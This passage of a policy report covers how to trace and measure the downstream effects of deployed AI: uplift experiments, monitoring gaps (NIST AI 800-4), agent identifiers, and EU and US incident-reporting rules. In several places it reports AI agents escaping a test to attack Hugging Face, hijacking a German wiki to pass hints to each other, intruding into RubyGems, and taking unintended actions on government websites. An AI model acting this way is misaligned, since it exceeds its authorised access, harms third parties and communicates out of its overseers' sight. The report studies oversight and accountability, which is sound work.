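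The effect of updating an AI system during a study depends on who receives the update. Suppose an AI assistant saves 10 minutes per task before an update and 30 minutes after it. If everyone with the assistant receives the update halfway through the study, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the estimated saving is 20 minutes, which is wrong for both versions. If some participants receive the update earlier than others, differences between versions can look like differences between people. Stepped-wedge trials are especially vulnerable to this because clusters that start later spend a larger share of their time with the newer version.

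*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends *pinning* the model, or using one fixed version throughout the study. This usually requires the developer's cooperation. If pinning is impossible, researchers can at least record which version each participant used. A larger study would then help them estimate each version's effect separately. Without that record, adding participants would only give them a more precise estimate of the versions' effects mixed together.

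A model pinned to one version for a study may be out of date by the time the results appear. Users also become more skilled with AI over time. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that, for this reason, repeating a study with the same people six months later could give a different result. Instead of pinning a version, researchers can define the treatment as access to whatever version the company currently offers. An employer may want to know the effect of that access, but no one can repeat the study exactly.

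### When nobody works without AI

The effect of AI compared with no AI becomes harder to estimate as fewer people are willing or able to work without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that even a control group with only ordinary internet access may encounter AI in search results.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it repeated an experiment with open-source developers. In both versions, developers listed tasks they planned to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second, which began in August 2025, included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

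METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

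Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 50% on the other half. If the developer submits only the first half, the experiment will estimate a saving of 10%, when the true average is 30%. Recruiting more developers who behave in the same way wouldn't correct the error. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments that assign everyone a fixed set of tasks.

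Occasionally a government creates an unexposed group, as Italy did when it temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023. Three studies of software developers on GitHub reached different conclusions about the ban's effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users released less software for two working days and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that productivity fell during the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, but reported that less experienced developers became more productive. The studies measured different outcomes in different groups of users, which may explain some of the disagreement.

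A short ban also shows only how people cope without a tool they are used to, not how they would work if the tool had never existed. As in a switchback experiment, people keep what they have learned from the tool, and they do not regain a neglected skill in a few weeks.

Researchers can also compare people who use the current model with people who use the next one, as the LessWrong posts *Cyborg evals* and *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggest. Participants are more likely to agree to this because nobody has to give up AI. The comparison shows what the next model adds, which helps a company decide whether to release it, but it does not show the effect of AI compared with no AI. Once no unexposed group exists, studying more users is not enough to estimate that effect, and researchers need older data or a model of how people would behave without AI.

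### Harms nobody thought to measure

A study usually can't detect a harm that its chosen outcomes don't capture. METR's experiment measured time per task, but some developers said that the quality of their code or the amount of documentation they wrote differed depending on whether they could use AI. An experiment that measured only time would count a quick, undocumented fix as an improvement, even if it made the next developer's work harder.

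Paskov and colleagues heard a similar warning about studies of misuse. To make such a study practical, researchers usually have to focus on one way of causing harm. If AI does not help participants with that one, it may still help with others that nobody tested.

Statistical methods can estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered, but only among failures that evaluators would recognise. If 1,000 test runs include five kinds of failure that each appeared exactly once, the *Good–Turing* estimate gives a 5 in 1,000 chance that the next run will reveal a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often developers check it, so they can continue testing until the bound is low enough.

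More test runs lower the bound, but the method depends on a rule for which outputs count as failures. If the rule covers only deleted files and leaked passwords, a polite and correct pull request that takes up a volunteer's evening will never count as a failure, however many runs the developers examine. The bound also gives a trivial new kind of failure the same weight as a disastrous one.

Researchers can look for more effects by asking the people affected, including those who never chose to use AI, what has changed for them. Afroz and colleagues similarly tested maintainers' complaints about AI-written contributions against three years of pull requests. Complaints can suggest what to measure, but people may blame AI for changes it did not cause, so researchers still need a separate comparison.

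Measuring more outcomes also produces more false alarms. The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials of AI set a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims instead of the usual 5%, which would cut the expected number of false alarms to a tenth. The stricter threshold makes real harms harder to detect in a study of the same size, but a larger sample would help in this case.

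## Who can see the whole chain, and who must report it?

Many of these obstacles would be smaller if researchers could follow an AI system's action to its outcome. Usually nobody can, because the records of different steps belong to different organisations.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent requests medical records through clinics' websites. The model's developer has the text that went into the model and the text that came out. The insurer can see its own workflow, where claims that used to take two weeks now take three days. The clinics see only that more requests are arriving through a form that anyone can fill in. If a receptionist falls behind and a patient waits longer for an appointment, the delay is recorded only in the clinic's diary, with no mention of AI.

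### The records an analysis would need to join

To estimate the agent's effect on waiting times, a researcher would need records from all three.

| Record | Who holds it | Why the researcher needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each request | Insurer, developer | To check that the request came before the delay |
| Model version | Developer | To avoid mixing the effects of different versions |
| Action the agent took | Insurer | To define the treatment |
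| Clinic that received the request | Insurer | To know whose diary to look in |
| Patients' later waiting times | Clinic | To measure the outcome |
| Waiting times without the agent's requests | Other clinics, or the same clinic earlier | To estimate what would have happened otherwise |

Matching the records is difficult even if everyone hands them over. Suppose the clinics' website receives 30 requests a minute and the insurer's log records times only to the nearest minute. Each of the agent's requests then has about 30 possible matches. If both sides recorded the same request number, each request would have only one. Without it, wrong matches would distort the estimate much as mislabelling who used AI would.

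Organisations also have reasons not to share their records. The insurer's log contains patients' names and illnesses. The developer may regard details of its model as trade secrets. A company that helps show its agent caused harm also gives the people harmed evidence to use in court.

### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report on what people who monitor AI systems find hard about the work. It draws on three workshops, held in April and May 2025, that included 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from 87 papers in the same way.

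The report divides monitoring into six categories. *Functionality* monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and *operational* monitoring checks whether its service stays consistent. *Human factors* monitoring examines how people and the system interact. *Security* monitoring looks for weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and *compliance* monitoring checks whether the system follows laws and standards. *Large-scale impacts* monitoring covers system properties with wide downstream effects.

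Downstream consequences belong mainly in the last category, but Rao and colleagues cover only AI systems and the components that interact with them directly. They exclude broader economic trends and social indicators, which probably rules out the clinic's waiting list. They found no settled way to measure benefits to people, and found that incident logs are poorly suited to harm spread thinly over many people. If the agent's requests delay 5,000 patients by a day each, no single patient has an incident to report. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have even less information about what happens after release.

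The parts of a large system often run on different machines that keep separate logs, and communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell which of two agents acted first. Employees also use AI through personal accounts, so even the insurer may not have a full record of its own workflow.

The report describes information sharing as immature. A developer learns how customers use its model only if a company that deploys the model monitors that use and passes the information on. Privacy law may forbid sharing logs without consent, and promises to business customers may prevent it too. No central body receives reports of serious flaws, and each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria for inclusion. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

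The NIST workshops provide good evidence of which problems practitioners recognise, but not of how much each one matters. NIST staff worked from notes instead of recordings, and two of the workshops were by invitation only. The workshops also took place more than a year before the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which might have changed participants' priorities.

### Identifiers and shared logs

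One proposed remedy is an *agent identifier*, a label or credential attached to an agent's requests so that the recipient can see where they came from. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal by South and colleagues to extend OAuth 2.0, a standard that websites use to grant access, so that agents have their own credentials. The clinic could then count agents' requests separately. If the insurer and the clinic also recorded the identifiers in a shared activity log, a researcher could match their records without guessing from timestamps.

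Even informal labels can help outsiders. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to leave each other results and hints. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), four outside researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents. But anyone can type a company's name into a web page, so a dependable identifier would need a digital signature that the recipient can check.

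People can also remove identifiers, and those with something to hide have the most reason to. Suppose 900 of the clinic's 1,000 agent requests carry an identifier and 9 of those 900 cause harm, an apparent rate of 1%. If 10 of the 100 unlabelled requests also cause harm, the true rate is 1.9%. The clinic will have attributed those 10 harms to people, so it will underestimate how often agents cause harm and overestimate how often people do.

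Identifiers can also expose users. Chan and colleagues warn that the time and details of an agent's activity may reveal who its user is, even if the identifier does not. A single request to a fertility clinic on a known date might be enough to identify a patient. Publishing only weekly totals would protect patients better, but researchers couldn't match those totals to one patient's wait.

Even a perfect log can't establish causation. It can show that an agent contacted the clinic and that a patient then waited nine days, but not how long the patient would have waited otherwise. At the overloaded review desk, for example, identifiers would have shown only that AI-written and handwritten requests waited equally long. Identifiers would be more useful in a switchback experiment, because they would let a clinic accept agents' requests only on randomly chosen days and compare its backlog on those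 days with its backlog on the others.

### What counts as an indirect cause in EU law

Reporting laws require companies to disclose particular events. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Under the EU's AI Act, a malfunction or other event involving an AI system counts as a serious incident if it "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident once it has established a causal link to the system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline depends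 on when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, became aware of the incident.

The Act doesn't give a number for "reasonable likelihood". In the earlier example of outages at firms with an AI coding tool, the probability that the tool caused any given outage was one third, and it is unclear whether that would be enough. The provider doesn't have to settle this before reporting, because Article 73 allows it to send an incomplete report and add to it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This rule could help investigators, who can't run resampling experiments on a model that its developer has replaced.

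The European Commission has proposed a broad reading of "indirectly". The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), gives the example of an AI system that analyses a medical test incorrectly. If a clinician relies on the analysis and the patient is harmed, the incident is reportable even though the clinician made the decision. The draft treats a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment in the same way. Under this reading, a causal mediator between the system and the harm does not remove the duty to report.

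To establish such a link, someone has to reconstruct the whole process. Infor.pl's *Nie każdy błąd AI można naprawić* (2026) lists what they must find out: the data the system received, the result it produced, who saw it, how they interpreted it and what they did next. The provider often has only the first two. Proving that the AI system was a but-for cause would also require showing that the clinician would not have made the same mistake without it.

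The Commission published this guidance as a draft on 26 September 2025, took comments until 7 November, and does not appear to have issued a final version. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as employment and law enforcement, and August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety legislation. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, most providers probably do not have to report under it until those dates.

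### Harms with no single culprit

Another weakness of the draft guidance for tracing downstream consequences is that it assumes one system and one event behind each incident, as Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. They point to the German petrol market, where prices rose as pricing programs reacted to each other. One station's adoption of a program made little difference unless its rivals adopted one too, so a provider that studied a single customer could correctly conclude that its software had no effect there and still have contributed to higher prices elsewhere.

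Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover interactions between systems and cumulative harm, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report. The second proposal seems easier to carry out. A gradual rise in prices has no obvious date from which to count a 15-day deadline, and slightly more expensive petrol may not count as one of the Act's four outcomes. A regular survey of which firms use which software would suit such effects better than incident reports.

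### General-purpose models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice sets deadlines. The table combines the deadlines in Article 73 with those listed in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law-firm network act legal.

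| Outcome | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the first cases showed that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, although TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm there, so it is unclear whether any deadline applied. OpenAI filed no formal report about a later-discovered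 intrusion into RubyGems, a registry of software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026).

It is also disputed whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt it, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before release. A Commission official thought the Act could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office about that attack.

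### The American demand of October 2026

The United States has no equivalent federal law. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The paper concludes that the attack on Hugging Face arguably met none of the four definitions in full. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer has to provide little more than a date and a short summary.

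On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted forms to government websites, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that the president had announced five days earlier. The group called notification a national security duty, not an option, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI*.

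The demand seems to have little legal force of its own. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it came with no sanctions and no stated way to check compliance. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the Force as a body that coordinates federal policy. The accord that six technology companies signed with the president in September is voluntary. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the president called its standards "morally binding".

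For causal analysis, however, the demand has an advantage over a duty to inform only a regulator, because the affected organisation holds the record of what happened next and may not know to look at it. Hugging Face announced its breach five days before OpenAI publicly said that its agents were responsible.

Companies' own rules can leave this kind of notice without a deadline. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. But Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that cases that may require notifying a third party can go into a slower track with no fixed timetable.

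### Reports, access and their costs

Incident reports alone can't show whether a system does more harm than good. Suppose hospitals report 40 serious errors among 100,000 patients whose doctors used an AI tool, and 60 such errors occurred among 100,000 similar patients whose doctors did not. The tool may have prevented 20 errors, but a regulator that received only the 40 reports could not know this. OpenAI likewise cautions that its published cases do not show how often models misbehave. To estimate an effect, researchers also need access to ordinary records, including those of people who did not use AI.

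The case for compulsory disclosure rests partly on companies' incentives. Arnold and Llerena argue that under a voluntary system, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. In the German wiki case, Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the activity and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A duty to report could change such a decision, but it can't help when the company hasn't noticed a problem, so outsiders also need a way to report.

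Mandatory reporting also has drawbacks. Preparing reports takes staff away from fixing the problem, and broad access to logs would put personal data and trade secrets in more hands. A badly designed duty can even reduce what anyone knows. If a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, it has a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters, and letting companies combine and anonymise some of them. This would reduce the burden, but anonymised totals can't be linked to the affected organisation's records.

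A narrower duty might provide much of the benefit. Companies could keep detailed logs for a fixed period, notify any outside organisation their agents had affected, and release the relevant records to an authorised investigator on request. Most logs would never leave the company. This would work well for tracing single incidents, but not for effects such as the clinic's longer waiting times, which nobody would recognise as an incident. For those, a regulator would need to collect routine data from many organisations and let approved researchers analyse it in a secure setting.

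Such data should probably not be open to everyone, because a public log of what firms' AI agents do could help those firms' rivals. Germany's public petrol prices similarly helped pricing software as well as drivers.
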